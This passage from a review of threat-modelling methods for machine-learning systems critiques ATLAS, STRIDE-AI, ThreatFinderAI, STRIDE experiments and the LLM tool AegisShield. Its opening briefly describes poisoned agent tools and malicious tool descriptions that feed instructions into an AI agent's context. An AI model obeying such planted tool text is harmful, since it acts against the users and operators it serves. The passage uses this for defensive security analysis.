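ATLAS has become more useful for this threat as MITRE has added attacks on agents. The company Zenity reports that it worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques, including one for poisoning the context that an agent uses. *MITRE ATLAS*, an online summary that relies partly on a vendor's account, dates the technique "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" to February 2026. An analyst searching the current catalogue for attacks on agents should find this technique quickly.

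Even so, matching a real system to these entries can take some work. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Akto, a security vendor, points out that ATLAS has no technique named after MCP and covers the risk under broader headings, such as tool definitions and an agent's use of tools. A newcomer who searched ATLAS for "MCP" might conclude that it didn't cover the risk.

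The table compares what the published categories would prompt an analyst to consider. A skilled analyst could do better with any of them.

| Starting point | Stolen weights | Malicious tool description |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI, by Mauri and Damiani | Early under "model parameters", not at all under "trained models" | Not at all |
| Asset types of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Early | Early, as a component of inputs |
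| ATLAS, by MITRE | Late, but with details of where thieves look | Early in the techniques for agents |
| ADMIn, by Kumar and colleagues | Extraction through queries is early, but copying the file is easy to miss | Under prompt injection, with no mention of tools |
| Data flow diagram with STRIDE | Early, if the diagram shows the file | Partly, and only if the diagram shows the description |

The two asset-centric methods differ from each other as much as they differ from ATLAS. An up-to-date list of either assets or attacks does better on the tool description than STRIDE-AI's 2022 list, so a list's age may matter more than which of the two it contains.

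Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. For the link checker, the university could start by listing everything that enters the agent's prompt and who writes it, which would include the tool's publisher. It could then look in ATLAS for what attackers have done with poisoned tools. Reading the tool's description before installing it would be a reasonable first precaution, but the publisher could change the description later, so the university would also need to save the approved version and have somebody review any change before it reaches the agent.

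## An automated asset-based tool and its test on users

Matching assets with threats by hand takes time, and someone has to repeat it whenever the system changes. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) at the University of Zurich automated the matching with ThreatFinderAI, an open-source web tool they describe in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. They considered Mauri and Damiani's work the closest to their own, but criticised its manual mapping and its reliance on a single case without users. They had seven people try ThreatFinderAI on the design of a real system.

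### From a drawing to a list of threats

The method has seven steps:

1. The user describes the system's purpose and picks the asset and the security property that matter most.
2. The user draws the system, including parts that a supplier runs.
3. The tool reads the assets from the drawing.
4. The tool looks up threats to those assets.
5. The user reviews the threats and keeps those that apply.
6. The tool suggests controls, and the user selects some.
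7. The user estimates what the remaining threats could cost, and the tool simulates the losses.

The tool can read the drawing because every symbol has a machine-readable label. It offers 72 AI symbols, one for each asset on ENISA's list, along with ordinary arrows and trust boundaries. The threats come from ENISA, MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide to AI threats and controls.

*ThreatFinderAI*, a 2024 conference demonstration by von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues, goes through the steps for a fictitious company that wants to add a language model to its customer-service chatbot. A trial at the telecommunications company Swisscom inspired the scenario. The presenter draws separate trust boundaries around the public website, the company's private cloud and the outside model provider, and makes data confidentiality the priority. One threat the tool suggests is that customers'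 personal details could reach the provider in prompts. As a control, the presenter selects data minimisation, which means keeping unnecessary personal details out of the prompts.

In the demonstration, the tool produces candidates quickly, but the presenter still decides which threats matter and which controls fit.

### Six categories instead of 72 assets

The user test comes from Sharif's bachelor's thesis, *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (2023), which tested a version of the tool called ThreatFinder. This version used only ENISA's catalogue. It replaced each asset with one of ENISA's six categories, such as data or tools, and listed every threat to that category. Raw data and labelled data therefore got identical threats, as did weights and hyper-parameters. The 2024 version still links threats to asset categories, together with life-cycle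 stages.

This makes the tool much less asset-centric than its 72 symbols suggest. Mauri and Damiani gave labelled data and raw data different property profiles, so the analyst at least has to consider what each asset needs. ThreatFinder discards the difference between the two kinds of data before it looks anything up.

The categories can also produce odd results. The data poisoning entry that Sharif prints lists processes, tools and models as affected assets, but not data. ThreatFinder would therefore list data poisoning if the university drew a computer processor, which ENISA counts as a tool, but not if it drew only its labelled archive.

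The security properties have a similar problem. Sharif adopted Mauri and Damiani's six definitions almost unchanged, and users can filter threats by any of the six. But the catalogue records only effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so selecting authenticity, authorization or non-repudiation does nothing. Sharif argues that the properties are connected, for example because a breach of integrity can also undermine authenticity. That may be true, but a user who selects non-repudiation would reasonably expect to see threats about people denying what they did.

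### The healthcare experiment

The test used AISym4MED, a platform under development for collecting and sharing clinical data and training models on it. Security and data science experts had listed 44 threats to the design. Some were specific to machine learning, such as poisoning and biased synthetic data, while others were ordinary security problems, such as stolen credentials and deleted logs. The experts counted some threats several times because they could occur in several places. For instance, data could leak from the browser interface, in transit or from a cloud database.

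The seven participants watched a video tutorial and read a description of the platform. They then placed asset symbols over an existing diagram, chose the properties that needed protection and saved the tool's list of threats. They didn't draw the system from scratch, choose controls or estimate losses, so the experiment tested only part of the method.

Von der Assen and colleagues write that none of the participants indicated any knowledge of cybersecurity, but Sharif writes that participant 3 had professional experience in IT security. The table gives each person's results, though Sharif published the length of the list only for participants who found all the relevant threats.

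| Participant | Degree | Knowledge of AI | Found all relevant threats? | Threats listed | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Master's, data science | Practical | Yes | 1,668 | 55 |
| 2 | Master's, data science | Practical | Yes | 901 | 70 |
| 3 | Bachelor's, software systems | Theoretical | Yes | 296 | 85 |
| 4 | Bachelor's, software systems | Theoretical | No | Not given | 52.5 |
| 5 | Bachelor's, information systems | Little or none | No | Not given | 52.5 |
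| 6 | Master's, pharmacy | Little or none | Yes | 1,232 | 75 |
| 7 | Master's, law | Little or none | No | Not given | 45 |

Four of the seven participants succeeded, including a pharmacist, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because ThreatFinder's library of 96 threats already covered all 44 on the experts' list. Anyone who placed one symbol from each category anywhere on the diagram and left the filter off would have received the whole library. Sharif knew this and chose not to tell the participants, but Participant 1 used every available symbol anyway.

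Participants therefore "found" a threat by getting the tool to list it, and didn't have to recognise it, explain it or say where in the platform it could occur. The failures also came from how participants used the tool. Participant 4 used all six categories but didn't select confidentiality, participant 7 placed no symbol for an actor, and participant 5 used only three categories.

Two of the successes are also puzzling because participants 2 and 6 didn't select availability, yet the experts' list includes denial of service and an unavailable database. These threats would have passed the filter only if their library entries also mentioned integrity or confidentiality. Sharif lists the experts' 44 threats but doesn't show which library entry covers each, so readers can't check this.

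The experts who wrote the list also marked the participants' work. An independent marker might have been stricter about what counts as a match. For example, the list includes cross-site scripting, an ordinary web flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, and the marker has to judge whether a general entry in an AI catalogue covers it.

Von der Assen and colleagues conclude that the results underscore the advantage of knowing about AI. Three of the four participants with theoretical or practical knowledge succeeded, compared with one of the three without. If knowledge made no difference and four of the seven succeeded at random, a split at least this favourable to the knowledgeable group would occur 37% of the time.

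### The cost of a complete list

ThreatFinder could list 1,668 threats from a library of 96 because it repeated the same threats for every asset in a category. Sharif subtracts the experts' 44 threats from each total and calls the rest noise. By that measure, 15% of participant 3's list and less than 3% of participant 1's were relevant.

These percentages make the tool look worse than it is, since they count every repetition as a false alarm and assume that the experts missed nothing. But someone still has to read the lists, and at one minute per line, participant 3's list would take about five hours and participant 1's about 28 hours. The 2024 paper acknowledges a significant number of false positives but omits these totals, which make the result look much less useful.

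Sharif suggests dividing the six categories into smaller ones so that the tool shows fewer threats for each asset. This would bring the tool closer to the asset-level mapping that its symbols imply. But someone would have to decide which threats belong in each smaller category, and a wrong decision could hide a threat.

The experiment had no comparison group doing the same task without the tool or with an attack-centric catalogue such as ATLAS. A simple comparison would have been a printout of ENISA's 96 threats, which would have been a perfect answer by the experiment's standard and a third as long as the shortest successful list. The results therefore can't show that drawing the system or identifying its assets helped anyone find a threat.

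The results do support two more modest claims. People without security training could use the software, although some needed help with the symbols. And if the experts' matching was right, ENISA's catalogue covered every threat they had thought of for this platform. The second finding supports threat catalogues at least as much as asset lists.

### What the participants thought of it

After the exercise, the participants completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with ten statements such as "I thought ThreatFinder was easy to use", scored from 0 to 100. The mean score was 62.14, a D on Sharif's grading scale. Von der Assen and colleagues describe this result as "acceptable usability".

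The mean is very uncertain because there were only seven people and their scores ranged from 45 to 85. Its 95% confidence interval is about 49 to 76, so the tool could plausibly be poor or fairly good.

Sharif argues that the effective score is higher because some responses deserve less weight. Participants 1 and 4 gave inconsistent answers, and participants 5 and 7 knew little about the field and made no obvious effort. Without these four, the mean rises to about 77. However, these four gave the lowest scores, and Sharif identified the reasons for discounting them after seeing their answers. Sharif also kept the score of 75 from participant 6, who knew little about AI too.

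The comments are more informative than the average. Several people didn't know how many symbols to place on each part of the diagram, and two had trouble finding symbols they had placed earlier. Four wanted to know how assets and threats were connected and why placement mattered. Their confusion was understandable, because placement didn't matter in the version they tested.

Sharif expects these difficulties to disappear when specialists draw their own systems from scratch, which the experiment didn't test. The confusion about placing symbols over an existing diagram would plausibly disappear, but drawing a system with 72 kinds of symbol could create other difficulties.

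### Simulating losses

The 2024 version added the loss simulation, which is meant for discussions with managers. The user estimates a range for the number of incidents and a range for the loss from each, and states a confidence level for both ranges. In the customer-service demonstration, von der Assen and colleagues assume one to three leaks of personal data, each costing $10,000 to $100,000.

The tool models the loss from an incident with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Most losses are moderate, but a few are very large. If the user is 90% confident that the loss will fall between about $10,000 and $100,000, the median loss is about $31,600, which is about 3.2 times the minimum and the same factor below the maximum.

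The tool models the number of incidents with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events. If the average is two, the probabilities of no incidents and of more than three are both 14%. In each of 100,000 runs, the tool draws values from both distributions and combines them into a total loss.

If each incident gets its own randomly drawn loss, these assumptions give roughly the following totals:

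| Tool's label | Meaning | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 20% of runs cost less | $20,000 |
| Expected | Half of the runs cost less | $65,000 |
| Pessimistic | 80% of runs cost less | $130,000 |

The label "expected" refers to the median loss, which could mislead a manager who is setting a budget. The average loss is higher, at about $81,000, because a few runs have very large losses.

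The Poisson distribution also can't represent every estimate a user might give. Whatever its average, the probability of one to three incidents is at most 73%, so the simulation will understate the confidence of a user who is 90% sure of that range.

Von der Assen and colleagues applied the method to a language-model application for a law firm to identify and discuss its strategic risks. Every pessimistic loss they report for it is higher than the largest number of incidents multiplied by the largest loss per incident. In the customer-service example, by contrast, that product is $300,000, more than twice the pessimistic loss. A very low confidence level could explain the law-firm figures, because it stretches the distributions far beyond the stated limits, but then the limits would mean little. The calculation may also contain an error.

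The law-firm case shows that an analyst can turn a diagram into figures that managers can discuss. It is weak evidence that the figures are right, because they rest on experts' estimates rather than records of what such incidents have cost. It also can't show that starting from assets improved the estimates, since the simulation would work the same way for a threat from any other source.

### Replacing the look-up with a language model

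A later master's thesis from the same group, *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (Wäspi, 2025), explored whether language models could help identify threats from a data flow diagram alone. Wäspi gave ThreatFinderAI a second way to find threats. The program converts the user's diagram and the threat descriptions in the OWASP AI Exchange into embeddings, then retrieves the descriptions most similar to the diagram. It can search separately for each asset, or once using a text description of the whole diagram.

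Searching separately lets the specific asset affect the results again, because "labelled data" and "raw data" can retrieve different threats. Wäspi compared the two approaches on two fictional systems, an app that predicts patients' health problems and a bank's service for detecting anomalies. Four interviewees, including a senior security expert and an economist, each chose four threats to each system, and the four most popular choices became the answer key.

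With the most successful way of dividing up the threat descriptions, both approaches could find all four threats:

| System | Threats listed when searching by asset | Threats listed when searching by whole diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Health app | 5 | 7 |
| Bank | 9 | 7 |

The lists are far shorter than those from the 2023 experiment. Searching by asset gave the shorter list for only one of the two systems, so this is not evidence that it works better in general.

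Wäspi uses "true positive rate" to mean the share of listed threats that were in the answer key. That share is precision, and among these four results it was 80% at best for the health app and 57% for the bank. The true positive rate is the share of the answer key that the program found, which was 100% in all four.

Even these results probably overstate the program's performance. The interviewees chose from a list of threats that the program could recognise, so the answer key couldn't include anything outside its library. Wäspi also picked the best settings using the same two systems, and the whole-diagram results come from different numbers of retrieved passages, 60 for the health app and 30 for the bank. But the results may understate precision, because a threat that only one interviewee chose counted as a false alarm.

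The original look-up was still available in the tool, so Wäspi could have run it on the same two diagrams. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new search and how much from smaller diagrams and a smaller library.

Wäspi also had six language models explain how a given threat applied to each system, and the interviewees rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, with an average of 4.1, partly because it referred to specific parts of the diagram. The smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 2.1 and described a threat that was irrelevant to the scenario. Gemini was the only one of the six that Wäspi didn't run locally, so a company using it would have to send a description of its system to an outside provider.

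## Other case studies and the standard of proof

Researchers have also applied STRIDE to machine learning in healthcare, network security and pedestrian detection. They mostly worked from diagrams, known vulnerabilities or project stages rather than assets, so their studies are a useful comparison with STRIDE-AI. The studies also differ in how thoroughly their results were checked.

### A healthcare system, element by element

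Jaal and Bahsi give the most detailed analysis in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025). In the system they analyze, sensors measure a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, and a phone app sends the readings to a medical institution. The institution trains its own model, which its central system queries for predictions that doctors and patients can use.

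The researchers start from a data flow diagram with 39 elements, 14 of which belong to machine learning: four programs (for data preparation, training, tuning and performance monitoring), one store of models, and nine data flows. They skip three flows that stay inside a trust boundary, such as the one carrying the trained model to the tuning program. Their chart of threats then leaves 46 combinations of element and threat to consider, with 24 for the programs, 4 for the store and 18 for the flows.

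Of the 18 threats reported, 8 are attacks specific to machine learning and 10 are ordinary ones. Analyzing both kinds together makes sense because an attacker often needs both. For example, to copy a model through queries, an attacker may first have to bypass the account's query limit.

The total of 18 means little by itself, because someone else could split the same list into 15 threats or 25. Poisoning appears once under the labelled data in transit and again under the program that prepares that data, while one confidentiality entry covers three data flows.

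The way an analyst draws a machine learning model in a diagram affects which threats they consider. Under Microsoft's STRIDE-per-element method, external entities get only spoofing and repudiation. Jaal and Bahsi criticise earlier researchers for drawing the model as an external entity, because an analyst following such a diagram would never consider that someone might alter or copy the model. Jaal and Bahsi instead draw a model registry as a data store, which adds tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

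This is an improvement, but their diagram omits the program that has to load the model and run it. It shows the central system sending queries straight to the registry and getting predictions back, although a registry only stores files and can't compute anything. If the researchers had drawn that program, their chart would have added spoofing and elevation of privilege, and they might have considered a fake prediction service that tells every patient they are healthy. An asset list would have helped here, because STRIDE-AI's list has an entry for deployed models with all six threats.

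To check their results, Jaal and Bahsi sent a survey to four people from their own professional networks with backgrounds in security and machine learning. All four agreed that the threats were relevant, but three also named threats they thought were missing or needed more attention, including insiders, privilege escalation and backdoors. The researchers replied that these were not specific to machine learning, but conceded that some deserved another look. They didn't try any of the attacks on a working system.

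The survey is better evidence that the listed threats are reasonable than that the list is complete, because a reviewer can easily agree with a listed threat but has to redo some of the analysis to notice a missing one.

Jaal and Bahsi also consider STRIDE-AI's failure analysis too complex for security staff who don't know safety engineering. That is plausible, but they didn't ask anyone to try both methods.

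### Intrusion detection, AI architectures and pedestrians

In 2022, Alatwi and Morisset modelled threats to a network intrusion detection system that uses machine learning. According to Jaal and Bahsi, the study used attack trees for attacks on the model and STRIDE for ordinary threats. The diagram showed preprocessing and training as programs but the deployed model as an outside party, so STRIDE would not prompt anyone to consider tampering with it. An attack tree could cover such tampering, but only if the analyst already knew to include it.

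In *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*, Marchal, Kirichenko and 19 colleagues from seven organisations (2022) present the threat model of SPATIAL, an EU research project. They review STRIDE and similar methods but find them too abstract to be of much practical value without experienced security experts. They add that most such experts don't yet know the attacks on machine learning.

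Their own analysis starts from nine vulnerabilities:

- **Algorithms:** poisoning, evasion, model theft, and inference of training data.
- **Supply chain:** compromised machine learning libraries, pre-trained models, and libraries that save and load models.
- **Deployment:** compromised platforms for training or for running the model.

They then ask how these affect three ways of training a model and three ways of running one. For instance, a company can run a model on a central server, run it on each user's device, or split it between several machines. They conclude that no arrangement is best for security, because each trades off security, privacy and performance differently.

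Marchal and colleagues recommend listing a system's assets, but they organise their analysis by vulnerability and architecture, so it is closer to the attack-centric approach. Because they analyse types of system rather than a particular product, they arrive at general requirements, such as checking the integrity of data and models whenever they change hands, and limiting how many parties take part in training. These requirements are sensible, but they can't show whether the method would find a flaw in a real system, as Mauri and Damiani's analysis found the unsigned labels.

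Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did include experiments in *SecMLOps*. They propose a way to build security into every phase of a machine learning project, with duties for eight roles, from business stakeholders to data engineers. They map threats to the phases, carry out a STRIDE analysis and choose controls specific to machine learning. Using a pedestrian detection system as their example, they evaluated its protection against several attack scenarios and examined how the security measures affected its performance. This trade-off matters because a defence that slowed a pedestrian detector could itself be dangerous.

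Such experiments can show that a defence works, but they provide less evidence about the threat analysis. Zhang and colleagues single out poisoning and adversarial examples as particularly effective attacks, both of which researchers had known about for many years. A team that had picked the same attacks from ATLAS could have tested the same defences and got the same results. To show that STRIDE contributed something, researchers would have to compare what analysts find with and without it.

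### Why precision and recall both matter

Such a comparison needs a way to score a list of threats. Besides precision, the share of the listed threats that are real, it needs recall, the share of the real threats that are on the list. If *TP* is the number of real threats an analyst lists, *FP* the number of wrong entries and *FN* the number of real threats the analyst misses, then

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) and recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*).

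Suppose the university's spam filter faces exactly ten real threats and three analysts examine it:

| Analyst | Threats listed | Real threats among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Ben | 200 | 10 | 5% | 100% |
| Carla | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% |

Most organisations would prefer Carla's list. Ana's has the highest precision but would leave the university unprepared for seven threats. Ben's has the highest recall, but someone would have to read 190 useless entries to find the ten that matter.

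Recall is much harder to measure, because somebody has to know all ten threats in advance. Jaal and Bahsi said they used a survey because they lacked such an answer key. For ordinary software, researchers have created answer keys and tested STRIDE with students.

### Ordinary STRIDE in the classroom

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. They had a description of about 50 pages and a published catalogue of threat trees. Two of the researchers marked the results independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the threats.

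On average, a team of students found 21 threats correctly, missed 39 and listed 5 wrong ones. Across the ten teams, precision averaged about 81% and recall about 36%. One team found 53 of 55 threats and another only 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer on the task didn't find more.

This was a descriptive study with no second method for comparison. Tuma and Scandariato later compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction in a controlled experiment with 110 students, published in 2018. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst goes through the exchanges between elements, such as a sensor sending a reading to a server. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment using a home monitoring system and 45 students, who were randomly assigned to the two variants and nearly all worked in pairs.

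| Study | Routine | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, 10 teams | Per element | 81% | 36% | 1.8 per person |
| Tuma and Scandariato, 110 students | Per element | 62% | Significantly different between the routines | 4.35 per team |
| | Per interaction | 58% | | 3.27 per team |
| Mbaka and Tuma, 22 teams | Per element | 40% | Not measured | 2.5 per team |
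| | Per interaction | 43% | Not measured | 3.57 per team |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Scandariato and colleagues counted the hours of every team member but excluded the time spent writing up the threats. At 1.8 correct threats an hour, each took 33 minutes of one person's time. Tuma and Scandariato's teams took 14 to 18 minutes per threat, but most had four or five members, so each threat took roughly an hour or more of their combined time. For Mbaka and Tuma's pairs, the combined time was 34 to 48 minutes. If an organisation's staff performed like these students, finding 20 real threats could take about 10 to 30 working hours.

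The precision figures aren't directly comparable either, because the markers used different rules. Mbaka and Tuma counted an entry as wrong if it lacked a description or an assumption, even if the threat itself was sensible. One team left out many of these details and had 7 correct entries and 63 wrong ones.

Neither controlled experiment found a significant difference in precision or in threats per hour, but the replication was too small to be conclusive. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two routines were equivalent, meaning that their precision differed by no more than 5 percentage points, and couldn't establish that they were.

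Precision varied widely between the teams, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, so an experiment of this size would probably miss a difference of less than about 30 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would have required about 115 teams for each routine, and the same chance of detecting a 20-point difference would have required about 29.

### What a fair test of STRIDE-AI would need

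These experiments concern ordinary software and compare two ways of going through a diagram. They don't show whether an analyst would do better to start from assets, but an experiment with a similar design could test this.

Researchers could randomly assign teams to use STRIDE-AI, STRIDE per element or ATLAS, and give every team the same description of a machine learning system and the same amount of time. The people marking the threat lists shouldn't know which method produced each one. If each team also analysed a second system with another method, the researchers could compare each team's results across methods, which would reduce the effect of differences in skill and might allow them to use fewer teams.

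The answer key would need particular care. Scandariato and colleagues accepted a threat only if it matched an entry in their catalogue, so a realistic threat missing from the catalogue would have lowered a team's precision. A study with that rule couldn't test whether an asset list reveals unpublished threats.

It would be better to plant some flaws in a test system. The organisers could add labels after the data had been signed, as at Lightsource, or leave a second copy of the weights on an unprotected server. They would then know at least some of the flaws in the system. If a team reported something unexpected, the organisers could try it on the system before marking it wrong.

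The participants should also include professional analysts. Students are easier to recruit, but a method that helps a beginner remember the basics may add little for an experienced analyst. STRIDE-AI could also help experienced analysts more than beginners, because it relies on knowledge of how assets fail, which a beginner may not have.

### AegisShield and the STRIDE-AI case

One study has used STRIDE-AI's solar case as a reference answer for testing a language model. Grofsky (2025) developed AegisShield, a program that asks users about their system and has OpenAI's GPT-4o write a threat model. The program adds recent vulnerabilities and threat reports to the prompt, produces three threats for each STRIDE category, and tries to match them to ATT&CK techniques. Grofsky tested it against 15 published STRIDE analyses, including Mauri and Damiani's 2022 paper, and ran it 30 times for each.

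Grofsky extracted 13 threats from Mauri and Damiani's paper and compared each with the three generated threats in the same STRIDE category, which makes 39 pairs per run and 1,170 in total. Another language model converted the sentences into embeddings and measured how similar they were, with a score of 1 for identical meaning. Grofsky counted a score of at least 0.7 as a match, and a run as successful if it contained at least one match.

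By this standard, all 30 runs on the STRIDE-AI case succeeded. But only 71 of the 1,170 pairs (6%) scored at least 0.7, and the average score was 0.48. Across all 15 cases, 7% of pairs reached the threshold, and 14 cases passed a statistical test of whether more than half of the runs succeeded.

One match per run is a very low standard. A run could pass by matching only one of Mauri and Damiani's 13 threats, a recall of 8%. If the other 17 generated threats were wrong, its precision would be 6%. Grofsky reports neither measure, so the results don't show how much of the expert analysis AegisShield reproduced.

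The two closest matches in the STRIDE-AI case both involve an attacker who deletes or alters logs to hide what happened. The expert threat they match is someone deleting login records to deny an action. This threat could apply to almost any computer system, so matching it is no evidence that the program can identify the ways machine learning fails. A harder test would be whether the program found that Lightsource's signatures didn't cover the labels.

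A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two threats are the same, either. In a case study of a window-cleaning business, AegisShield suggested that an attacker could intercept requests and change their data. The expert had written that an attacker could obtain secret access keys because the system put them in web addresses. The pair scored 0.84, presumably because both sentences mention the same kind of request and the same part of the system. But the business would need to protect the requests from alteration to address the first threat, and move the keys out of the web addresses to address the second.

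The scoring can also underrate the program, because it measures similarity to an expert's list and gives no credit for a valid threat that the expert overlooked. In one run on the STRIDE-AI case, AegisShield sensibly warned that unauthorized users might see the metadata attached to sensor readings, a risk that Mauri and Damiani's data profiles for the case omit.

Grofsky argues that the program had no prior exposure to the expert threats. This is hard to verify because, as Grofsky acknowledges, OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data. Mauri and Damiani published their paper more than a year before the model's release, so it could have been in that data. A system that nobody had described publicly would be a better test.

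AegisShield produces a threat model in less than ten minutes, and its descriptions are slightly easier to read than the experts'. A team could reasonably use its output as a first draft if someone who knows the system reviews it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do much better. But repeating Grofsky's test with them would reveal little, because nearly all the cases already passed.

### The evidence by type

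The table sorts the studies by how their authors checked the results. A study can appear under "confirmed attack" if its authors attacked a working system, even if their threat model did not lead them to the attack.

| Type of evidence | What it can establish | Studies that start from assets | Other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | An analyst can apply the method to a realistic design | Lightsource case by Mauri and Damiani; Enterprise RAG case by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Intrusion detection system by Alatwi and Morisset; AI architectures by Marchal and colleagues |
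| Expert review | Experts agree with the threats, or list similar ones | — | Healthcare system by Jaal and Bahsi; AegisShield by Grofsky |
| User test | How well people do with the method | Zurich test of ThreatFinder, with seven users | Newspaper system by Scandariato and colleagues, with 57 students |
| Controlled comparison | Whether people do better with one method than with another | — | STRIDE per element and per interaction, by Tuma and Scandariato and by Mbaka and Tuma |
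| Confirmed attack | An attack works on a running system, or a defence stops it | Email chatbot by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, whose asset layers didn't reveal the flaw; travel planner by Gandhi and colleagues, who wrote rules for the attack beforehand | Pedestrian detection by Zhang and colleagues |
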